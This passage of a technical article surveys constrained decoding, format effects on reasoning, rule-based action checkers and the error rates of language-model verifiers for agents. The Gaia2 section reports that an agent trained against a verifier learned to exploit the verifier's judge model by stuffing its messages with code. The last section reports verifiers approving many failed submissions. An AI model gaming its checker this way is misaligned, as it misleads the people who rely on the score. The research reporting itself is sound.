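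The table compares the function-call schemas with the hard GitHub schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: compliance | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
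| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | under 1% | not reported |

The four open engines and the prompt-only runs used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so a larger model would probably do better in the prompt-only runs. OpenAI's and Google's engines ran with those companies' own models. The test dates from January 2025, and the engines may have improved since.

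Most of an agent's actions are closer to the function calls than to the hard schemas. Even so, engines did not always produce valid output for the schemas they accepted. Some of these failures were timeouts, because Geng and colleagues counted an engine as failing if it took more than 40 seconds to prepare the schema or to write the output. Outlines lost most of its points to this time limit.

Some engines also accept a schema but enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues tested this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar rejected schemas in only three groups but let invalid output through in 38. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 and let invalid output through in one. When an engine rejects a schema, the developer at least knows that something is wrong. An ordinary schema check on the finished output would catch what a permissive engine lets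 through.

The opposite fault, blocking output that the schema allows, is harder to notice. It acts as a false reject before the agent has finished writing, so the agent produces something else.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, stated in August 2026 that the older JSON mode ensures only that a reply is valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also ensures that it follows the developer's schema. JSON mode would therefore allow all four of the faulty peace offers. Developers turn on Structured Outputs for tool calls with a setting called "strict".

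OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported 100% compliance in the company's own evaluation when this mode launched in 2024. In JSONSchemaBench, OpenAI's compliance was 100% in several collections but 97% and 92% in two of the GitHub ones, and its engine achieved these rates partly by rejecting most of the harder schemas. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* reports that at launch the mode supported only a subset of JSON Schema and did not allow optional fields. The model can also refuse a request on safety grounds. The program then receives a refusal message instead of an action, so a secretary needs a rule for handling refusals.

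### Does a required format make models reason worse?

Tam and colleagues started a long dispute by reporting that format requirements make models worse at reasoning. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and other models of that period on school mathematics, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. The models generally did best when they answered in ordinary language and worst in JSON mode. But JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

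One cause of the lower scores was the order of the fields. In the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning in JSON mode, so it answered before working the problem out. Parsing errors were another cause in at least one case. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on the mathematics problems when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, but 23% when it specified them. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of this model's JSON replies to the mathematics problems could not be parsed, although they argue that parsing errors were not the main reason for the losses they found. Their argument better fits Llama 3 8B, which scored about 38 points lower in JSON on the last-letter task with almost no parsing errors.

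Kurt responded for .txt in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. In the last-letter example he examined, the prompt for JSON mode told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt, and the model then got 77% right with constrained decoding and 73% without it. It also did slightly better with the constraint on the other two tasks.

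Kurt also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers extract answers from ordinary text. He scored one set of recorded replies in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second language model that Tam and colleagues had used, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

Although .txt has a commercial interest in the result, Castillo independently reproduced it for Llama 3 8B in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. He then tested GPT-4o-mini. It scored about the same in either format on two tasks, but on the object-swapping task it got 95% right in ordinary language and 90% with a strict schema. When he added three worked examples to each prompt, those scores fell to 93% and 66%.

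*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately, testing ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. On the reasoning tasks, the open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a grammar engine also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

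Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked to use a format. But when an engine forced GPT-5.4 nano to write its mathematics answers in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It sometimes filled the answer field with a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training covered only JSON.

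Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. Let Y* be the correct answer, written as T tokens, and let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. If Y* satisfies the schema, the engine never blocks any of its tokens. It only divides their probabilities by Z_t, which is at most 1, so

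P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

In the peace offer, this is the rise from 30% to 75% for the number 10.

The proof counts an answer in the wrong format as a wrong answer. That is reasonable if a program will execute the output, but a person reading the offer would accept "ten" as well as 10. If both count as correct, the model was right 90% of the time before the engine intervened and 75% afterwards. Geng and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an engine blocks the comma in "89,000" and the model continues to 890000. The proof also assumes that the reasoning is already complete, so it leaves out any effect the engine might have on the reasoning.

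In tests on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from rules about the answer's content, such as requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task. Writing the eight countries into a schema would help an agent in the same way.

These experiments mostly used puzzles, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calls. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested a task closer to an agent's work, in which a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether or not an engine enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, one request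 for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. If the unconstrained entries were already valid, an engine that blocked only invalid text would have blocked almost nothing. The engine may have required a narrower layout than the schema did, or the two setups may have differed in some other way. The test covered only one small model and one task, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about other agents, but the result shows why a developer should test correctness separately from validity.

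In Ray's larger test, with three small models and five kinds of task, enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%. The share that was both valid and correct hardly changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Without enforcement, a parser would have stopped many of these wrong replies, since malformed output can be a sign that the reasoning has failed too. Retrying doesn't catch valid but wrong replies either, because it begins only after a format check has failed.

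Separating the reasoning from the formatting avoids most of the loss. Lee and colleagues found that letting open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), proposes doing both in one reply. The model reasons freely until it produces a particular token, and then the engine starts enforcing the schema. An agent can do the same by reasoning about its options in ordinary language before it writes the action.

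### Which checks need a language model

An ordinary program can catch all four defects in the peace offer. It returns the same result for the same action, however long the game has lasted, and can report exactly which field is wrong to the agent. WarAgent's secretary checks action names and inputs in conversation with the country agent, but that conversation is unnecessary if the country agent writes its actions as JSON.

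Ordinary code can check some simple rules that a schema can't express, without a language model. For example, a few lines of code can limit the sum of CosmoAgent's growth factors, which JSON Schema can't do.

AgentFixer uses language models to check whether an agent's inputs and outputs match a schema. This makes sense when the format is described only in the prompt's prose, as it can be in an existing system. Its tools flagged problems at rates of 64% to 88%, and Mulian and colleagues say many of these problems did not cause a task to fail. Once a developer has written the format as a schema, an ordinary program can do this check with less compute.

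A language model is more useful for repairing an action, because it can infer that "Offer Peace" probably means "Present Peace Agreement". Comparing the names can't establish that. The repaired action should then go through the parser, the schema check and the lookup again, and the agent should confirm that the repaired action is the one it intended.

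## Checking an action against the rules and the current state

The three format checks would accept France's peace offer even if France and Germany were not at war. To catch that error, a checker needs the rules of the game and a record of what has happened so far.

Programmers state such rules as preconditions, which must be true before an action, and postconditions, which must be true afterward if the action worked. Austria-Hungary's acceptance failed a precondition. For France's peace offer to Germany, the precondition is that the two countries are at war, and the postcondition is that Germany has an offer from France waiting for an answer. A checker can stop a wrong action by testing its preconditions. Testing postconditions happens too late to stop the action, but it can keep an agent from acting as if a failed action had worked.

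### A state machine for alliances

In WarAgent's example, the secretary stops Austria-Hungary from accepting an alliance that Britain never requested. A short program can enforce this rule with a state machine, which lists the possible states and the actions that change one state to another. An alliance between two countries needs four states: none, requested, allied and betrayed.

| Action | State required before | State afterwards |
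|---|---|---|
| Request | none | requested |
| Accept | requested by the other country | allied |
| Reject | requested by the other country | none |
| Publish | allied | allied |
| Betray | allied | betrayed |

The program keeps one entry for each pair of countries, recording the state of their alliance and the country that made the last request.

```
check(actor, action, target):
    entry = record[actor, target]
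    if entry.state != state_required[action]:
        refuse and report entry.state
    if action is "accept" or "reject":
        if entry.requester != target:
            refuse and report "target has made no request"
    approve

update(actor, action, target):    # runs after the action takes effect
    entry = record[actor, target]
    entry.state = state_afterwards[action]
    if action is "request":
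        entry.requester = actor
```

Here are a valid sequence and an invalid one. The invalid sequence follows France's moves in the run that Hua and colleagues published, where the secretary allowed the acceptance.

| Sequence | Action | Entry before | Verdict | Entry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | France requests an alliance with Russia | none | approve | requested by France |
| Valid | Russia accepts | requested by France | approve | allied |
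| Valid | Russia publishes the alliance | allied | approve | allied |
| Invalid | France requests an alliance with Russia | none | approve | requested by France |
| Invalid | France accepts an alliance from Russia | requested by France | refuse | requested by France |

The same rules would have stopped Russia from publishing its alliance with the United States a round before accepting it.

The program compares one entry with a fixed rule, so the same entry gets the same result in round 5,000 as in round 5.

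The verdict is exact only if the record and the rules are right. In WarAgent, all countries act at once, so France and Russia could request an alliance from each other in the same round. The program above would approve whichever request it processed first and refuse the other, although a designer might prefer to treat mutual requests as an agreement. The rules also never return a betrayed alliance to "none", so two countries could never reconcile after a betrayal.

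The checks also don't cover free text. Sending a message has no precondition, so Britain and Russia could still discuss their imaginary treaty. But if the program kept a similar record for treaties, it would show "none", and neither country could publish or betray the treaty.

### Plan validators and LLM-Modulo

Planning researchers have described actions in this way for decades. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with their preconditions and effects. A plan validator begins with the starting state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and moves on to the next action. The plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches it and the goal is true at the end. This check takes a single pass through the plan, whereas finding a plan may require searching an enormous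 number of action sequences.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, applies this division of labour to language models. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and external verifiers test it against a formal description of the domain. If the plan fails, the model tries again. The verifiers are sound, meaning they never pass a plan that breaks the rules they contain, however unreliable the model is. The framework may still produce no plan, because the model may never propose a valid one.

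This position paper bases its argument on earlier research that questions whether language models can plan or check their own plans, and it discusses two case studies of the framework. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats one of the main criticisms of claims that models can plan. Some apparent successes come from tasks whose subgoals hardly affect one another. In others, a person repeats the prompt until the model produces an acceptable plan, which makes the person the verifier.

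Today's agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. External verifiers are still useful because even an agent that usually plans well can break a rule.

Checking actions against rules requires a developer to describe every action, keep the descriptions up to date, and settle cases that the original wording left open. For example, WarAgent's mobilization rule could be read as covering declarations of war or only fighting. The developer has to choose one reading, and if they wrongly choose the first, the program will refuse legitimate declarations every time. LLM-Modulo also uses language models as approximate sources of knowledge about a domain, so a model could draft such rules for a person to correct.

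### How much rule checks help

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how rule-based checks affect agents' success in a game. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must put each object in the right bin. Each agent can reach only its own side and the middle, and knows only some of the clues to where the objects belong (for example, that two objects go in the same row). On its turn, an agent can move an object or, in some versions of the game, share a clue or ask for one.

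Before each turn, the model wrote four candidate actions and a program chose the first valid one. The researchers compared three such programs:

- **The affordance verifier** tests whether a move is physically possible. The object has to be where the agent believes it is, and the bin has to be within reach.
- **The communication verifier** refuses messages that repeat known information or ask about an object already in place.
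- **The reasoning verifier** makes both kinds of check and also combines clues. If A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, it infers that A and C do too, and refuses a move that would separate them.

The table shows how often agents running on Llama 3.1 8B finished the game when they wrote out their reasoning first. Each figure comes from 300 games with four to six objects.

| Agents can | No verifier | Affordance | Communication | Reasoning |
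|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 89.3% |
| Only share | 37.0% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| Only ask | 56.7% | 62.3% | 55.3% | 82.7% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 42.7% | not applicable | 54.3% |

The affordance verifier raised success by 2 to 7 points. The communication verifier raised it by up to 9 points but lowered it slightly when agents could only ask. Most of these figures have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The reasoning verifier helped much more, adding 10 to 40 points across all the models tested. In games with seven or eight objects, more than the agents had seen in training, it raised success from 31% to 76% when agents could share and ask.

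Some of that gain comes from the program solving part of the puzzle for the agent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning verifier is also the hardest to transfer, because it works on an explicit network of clues and a new domain would need new algorithms. Most environments allow checks of whether an action is physically possible.

The verifier did not remove every error, even among those it could detect with certainty. When agents could share and ask, they tried to pick up an object from the wrong place in 8.3% of steps without the reasoning verifier and 2.9% with it. Presumably all four candidates were invalid in the remaining cases. The candidates were probably often alike, since the researchers used a setting that keeps a model's outputs similar.

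### Checking that an action worked

A state record becomes inaccurate if a program updates it based on a misleading reply from a tool. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways this can happen. A request may time out after the server has completed it. A change may succeed but not be visible yet. A tool may report success after completing only part of an action, or another agent may have changed the data since the first agent last read it. An agent that treats every error message as correct will repeat actions that already worked, and a customer may receive the same message twice.

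Their solution tests the postcondition before repeating anything. They define it as a function C of the state S′ after the action, which equals 1 if every intended effect is present and 0 otherwise. For an invoice entered in a table, it is

C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is right] ∧ [its amount is right]

where ∧ means "and". A check that looked only for the row would accept a half-finished entry.

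The checker can return unknown as well as true or false, because a change may have happened but not be visible yet. After an unclear reply, the program that wraps the tool waits briefly and runs the check. The program counts the action as done if the result is true, repeats the action if it is false, and waits and checks again if it is unknown. Every attempt carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a request it has already processed.

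Mansoor and colleagues tested this in a simulator with two workflows, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, using Gemini Flash-Lite. The baseline agent simply retried after an error. At the highest fault rate, checking raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100% and reduced the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% to 20%. On the invoice task, success was already 96%, but the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 76% to 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The comparison also overstates the benefit of checking, because the researchers told the baseline agent to leave out idempotency keys.

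In a separate test on the customer task, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs. Those that checked and then retried when necessary succeeded in about 72%, and those that retried blindly in about 58%. The gap between the first two groups may be due to chance, but a retry also gives the tool another opportunity to fail.

The study also shows how easily a postcondition can omit a requirement. The customer task requires exactly one welcome message, but the printed postcondition covers only the account's status and activation date, so an account would pass with two messages or none. This may explain how the checked agents could succeed in every run while duplicating actions in a fifth of them. Mansoor and colleagues say that a system can't infer the postcondition from the tool call alone, so a developer has to write one for each task.

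### Dividing the work between programs and models

An exact comparison works for an invoice number but not for the wording of an email. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of check in a test of agents that use a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service.

Their verifier ignores actions that only read information, because an agent can search in many ways without changing anything. It compares the actions that do change something with a reference list that human annotators prepared for the task. The agent must have used the same tools the same number of times. The verifier then goes through the reference actions in order of dependency and looks for an action by the agent that matches each one:

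- A program compares fields that have to be exact, such as the identifier of the email that the agent is answering.
- A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges whether flexible fields such as the text of a message are equivalent to the reference.
- A program confirms that the agent had already taken every action on which this one depends. Independent actions can come in any order.
- If the task sets a time, a program allows the agent to be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

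The researchers labelled 450 trajectories by hand and compared this verifier with a language model that judged without the program's checks.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Programs and language model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that were correct, so nearly half of those that the language model accepted on its own were wrong. Recall is the share of correct trajectories that the verifier accepted.

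Much of this accuracy depends on the reference list, which a secretary agent does not have. If it had the list, it could carry out the actions itself. Without the list, it could still compare identifiers exactly and test dependencies, but could not tell whether the agent had done everything the user wanted.

The reference list also causes false rejects. If it contains a message sent through one chat app and the agent uses another, the verifier rejects the run, even if the user would not mind. Froger and colleagues try to avoid this by writing tasks that leave only one acceptable set of changes.

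When the researchers used the verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to exploit the verifier's language model. It filled its final message with increasingly complex code, which caused the model to accept wrong answers. An added check on message style stopped this.

AgentFixer, the IBM system, also divides its checks between programs and models. Four of the fifteen checks that Mulian and colleagues list use fixed rules to find strange characters, excessive repetition, errors in Python code, and mismatches between the facts in a model's input and output. The mismatch check could catch an agent that reads a vibration level of 1.61 and writes 2.46, provided both numbers appear in the same exchange. The other eleven checks use language models to judge, for example, whether an action follows from the reasoning given for it.

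AgentFixer ran on logs of finished work. Its fifteen checks examine text and have no separate record of the environment's state. Mulian and colleagues argue that agent systems also need a layer that refuses a tool call with unmet preconditions even if its JSON is valid, but none of the fifteen checks does this.

### Generating the checks automatically

If writing rules takes most of the effort, a language model might write them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a coding agent write a checking program for each task. The agent sees the task and the initial state of the environment, but no solution or attempts, because the program has to be ready before anyone tries the task. The program judges completed attempts, so it tests postconditions rather than proposed actions.

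Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence that the program will receive, with the rule that the environment's state outweighs anything in the conversation. The second is a library of 19,603 domain rules, covering finance, law, airlines and banking, which the agent can search. The third is a set of nine short principles for writing a good check. One is that each check should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

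In one banking task, the agent must verify a customer's identity. The researchers took a correct run and removed the step that records the verification. The ordinary coding agent's checking program accepted the altered run because the conversation contained the customer's date of birth. The program from Veritas rejected it because the database had no verification record. A secretary agent's actions need the same check against stored records, since the agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

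In an airline task, a silver member buys a basic economy ticket and asks for her full free baggage allowance. Without the additions, Claude Code assumed that basic economy includes no free bags, and its program rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the additions, it found a rule in the library that ties the allowance to membership.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the generated programs' verdicts matched those of the benchmarks' official checkers, and counted a missing verdict as wrong. The table shows the results on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks, when they removed one addition at a time.

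| Version of Veritas | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.787 |
| Without the list of evidence | 0.726 |
| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 |
| Without any of the three | 0.563 |

Without the principles, the domain rules and the list of evidence did more harm than good. The agent wrote more tests, and these rejected more correct attempts. Giving a checker a long rulebook may therefore make it stricter but less accurate.

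Zhang and colleagues ran most versions only once. Two runs of the same setup differed by up to 0.083, so the effect of removing the list of evidence could be chance, but the drop to 0.250 is far too large to be. They had also used these tasks while designing Veritas. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks added after the design was finished, agreement was only 0.465. The generated programs rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so a checker like this would block more good results than it let through.

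Checks written by people tend to have the opposite fault of accepting incorrect attempts. When the researchers tested the official checkers of 146 τ²-bench tasks, 33 accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong input. In another 24 tasks, the database comparison could not distinguish a correct run from doing nothing. The researchers excluded all 57 tasks from their scoring.

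### What rules leave out

A complete and correct set of rules would still permit bad decisions. The alliance program lets any ally betray any other, though whether that is wise depends on the rest of the war. It would not stop the senseless declarations of war in WarAgent, because they broke no rule. A designer could forbid attacks on the enemy of an enemy, which would have stopped Britain from attacking France. But that rule would also stop a country from fighting two rivals that were at war with each other, which is sometimes necessary. The program will make more false rejects as the designer tries to write more good judgement into its preconditions.

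Rules also can't determine what a user meant. In one Gaia2 task, the user asks the agent to schedule an hour of yoga at six o'clock on each of six days and report any conflicts. A program can find every calendar entry that overlaps with those hours, but it can't determine whether the user would count an all-day entry, such as a friend's birthday, as a conflict. If the agent misreads the request and books the wrong week, every booking can still satisfy the calendar's preconditions, and the postcondition checks will pass because the sessions it booked are in place. A checker has to compare the bookings with the user's words to catch the mistake, and most systems use another language model for that.

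## How often language-model checkers are wrong

A language model that checks a booking against the user's words may reach the wrong verdict. How often it does depends partly on the model and partly on the information it receives.

### What a model checker receives

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for a verifier in a system called HEART. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, a router fills in the inputs for each step, and a tool carries it out. The verifier then receives the tool's result, the planner's description of the step and the tool's schema, and judges the result by four criteria. The last column of the table adds what a checker would need to see to apply each criterion.

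| Criterion | Question | Needed to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Does the result achieve the step's objective? | The step and the result |
| Argument consistency | Do the inputs fit the user's intent and the schema? | The user's request, the inputs and the schema |
| Execution validity | Did the tool run without errors and return the right kind of data? | The result and the schema |
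| Constraint satisfaction | Does the outcome respect permissions, rate limits and business rules? | The rules and often a record of earlier actions |

The verifier returns a JSON object with a verdict on each criterion, and the step fails if any criterion does. The planner then receives a diagnosis and makes a new plan, up to three times. Jin and colleagues instruct the verifier to name the exact fault, such as a card number that arrived as text instead of an integer, and not to speculate about faults that the result and the schema do not show.

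The verifier's listed inputs don't include the user's request, which it needs to judge argument consistency. So if the planner wrote the wrong week into the steps for the yoga sessions, the verifier would have no evidence of the mistake. The inputs also leave out the business rules, unless a developer has written them into the schema. The inputs are best suited to judging execution validity, which a program could mostly do without a language model. And because this verifier examines a step only after the tool has run, it can't prevent a wrong booking, whereas a secretary agent could.

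By default, every component of HEART runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When Jin and colleagues moved the planner, router and verifier to the much stronger GPT-5.4, success on τ²-bench's customer service tasks rose by only one or two percentage points, for example from 72% to 74% on airline tasks. The test changed three components at once, so it doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. The verifier never receives the customer's request, so even a very good model couldn't check a booking against it.

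### Why checking can be easier than solving

Developers add checkers because they hope that judging an answer is easier than finding one. This seems true for many problems. For example, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to colour a map of 20 countries with four colours. Finding one in which no neighbours match may take a long search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

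Other claims are as hard to check as they are to establish. The shopping agent described earlier, for example, read 100 products and concluded that nothing in the shop qualified. A single qualifying product would refute that conclusion, but a checker would have to read the whole catalogue to confirm it, which was the agent's original task. There is also no exact procedure for deciding whether an email is polite enough.

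Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection to the argument that checking is easier. That argument counts the steps in an exact procedure, such as looking at each border in turn, but a language model may not follow that procedure. They suggest that models do something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles their training data. If so, a short checking procedure doesn't make checking easier for a model.

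### Early tests of self-correction

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 solve three kinds of puzzle: making 24 from four numbers, colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours, and planning how to move blocks into a given arrangement. GPT-4 also checked its own answers in separate prompts. When it found fault with an answer, it tried again, with the criticism and all earlier attempts in its context, for up to 15 rounds.

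GPT-4's checking made the results worse in almost all of these puzzles, because it often rejected valid solutions. The results improved substantially when a program that checked answers exactly took over the checking. The program's feedback added little, since Stechly and colleagues kept most of the gain by repeatedly asking GPT-4 the original question, without feedback, until the program approved an answer.

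A short calculation shows why the checker's accuracy matters so much in this loop. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, FA the checker's false accept rate (the share of wrong answers it approves) and FR its false reject rate (the share of right answers it refuses). If the attempts are independent, the answer that ends the loop is right with probability

P(right | approved) = p(1 − FR) / [p(1 − FR) + (1 − p) · FA]

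An exact checker never approves a wrong answer. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent attempts produce at least one right answer 89% of the time. But if the checker approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones, an approved answer is right only 33% of the time, however many attempts are made.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction on more ordinary questions. A model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so it could not abandon a right answer.

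| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier papers had reported gains like those in the last column as evidence of self-correction. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model. The common-sense test is also multiple choice, and Stechly and colleagues point out that a solver can find the answers to such a test by elimination if someone tells it each time it chooses wrong.

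How much accuracy fell after review depended on the model and the wording of the review prompt. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on school mathematics with the default wording. GPT-4-Turbo lost half a percentage point on each test, or one question out of 200, when prompted to verify its answer and explain. The evidence that review harms the stronger models is therefore weaker than the evidence that it fails to help them.

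Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from unfair comparisons. In one writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the original prompt had left out. With a better original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Debate between copies of GPT-3.5 also did worse in a fair comparison. Two rounds of debate, which used nine responses, got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, while a majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%. The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied improved on the groups' first majority vote, but a vote among more answers might have done the same.

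### What changed with reasoning models

All of these models are now obsolete. Today's reasoning models write out and revise their work before they answer, and researchers have trained models specifically to check and correct themselves. Agents can also run the code they write and see compiler errors, which are a form of outside feedback. Huang and colleagues' negative result covers only models without such feedback. However, when Sinha and colleagues asked Qwen3 reasoning models to recheck a running total without tools, the models hardly improved.

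In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten newer models check their work when they have tools. Each model attempted the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. Three language-model judges marked where the agent first had a complete solution and recorded the result of its next check. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was correct.

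In one task, an agent running on GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in a language whose proofs a program can check. Its first proof failed to compile, and the error message identified the faulty line. The agent corrected that line, recompiled the proof without errors and stopped.

The agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, although their basic prompt didn't tell them to. When they reported an error, it was real 92.65% of the time. But they caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and they repaired 49.36% of the errors they correctly detected. When they found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time. These figures are averages over all ten models, six of which appear in the table.

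| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
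| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

A clean check is weak evidence mainly because only 32% of the first solutions were right, on average. The agent's check passed about 90% of these, but it also passed nearly 39% of the wrong ones, which were much more numerous. With these values, the formula gives a 52% chance that a solution that passed is right, close to the measured figure. The same check would be stronger evidence if the agent's first solutions were usually right.

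The four strongest models detected a smaller share of their own errors than the Qwen models did. This probably doesn't mean they are worse at checking, because a model that avoids simple mistakes is left with subtler ones, which are less likely to produce an error message. The strong models were much better at repairing errors, and all ten models improved between their first and final solutions, by 25.4 points on average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had earlier lost accuracy by reviewing their answers. The main fault has also changed, from rejecting right answers to approving wrong ones.

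The detection rate covers only the first round of checks, so it understates how many errors the agents eventually found. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose 36.5 points between its first and final solutions, but fixing errors found in the first round can explain only about 20 of those points. Most of the remaining gain presumably came from later checks. Some "first solutions" may also have been drafts that the agent intended to test, which would make their low accuracy less alarming.

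The judges' labels contain errors too. On 20 trajectories that people had reviewed, the three judges labelled between 77% and 87% entirely correctly. All three agreed on the exact point of the first complete solution in 74% of trajectories, and a majority vote settled most of the rest.

### Verifiers that approve failed work

An agent may miss an error that a separate verifier would catch. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents on sets of up to 155 tasks, drawn from a collection of 851 task types, most of them based on bug reports for open-source software. The planner reads the full requirements but can't see or change the project's files. The executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. The verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the executor's test logs, then approves or rejects the submission.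 It can't edit the project's files or run commands.

Each agent works in its own container, a closed environment where the operating system limits it to the files it may use. No single agent can read the requirements, do the work and approve it. A script then grades the submission against a fixed list of checks, all of which it must pass.

To measure the verifiers' errors, the researchers tried every assignment of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles, in 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade. The grader failed 778 of those submissions. The verifiers approved 384 (49.4%) of the failed submissions, although their instructions were to approve only submissions that met every requirement.

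| Verifier | Verdicts | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| All | 1,083 | 49.4% | 6.6% |

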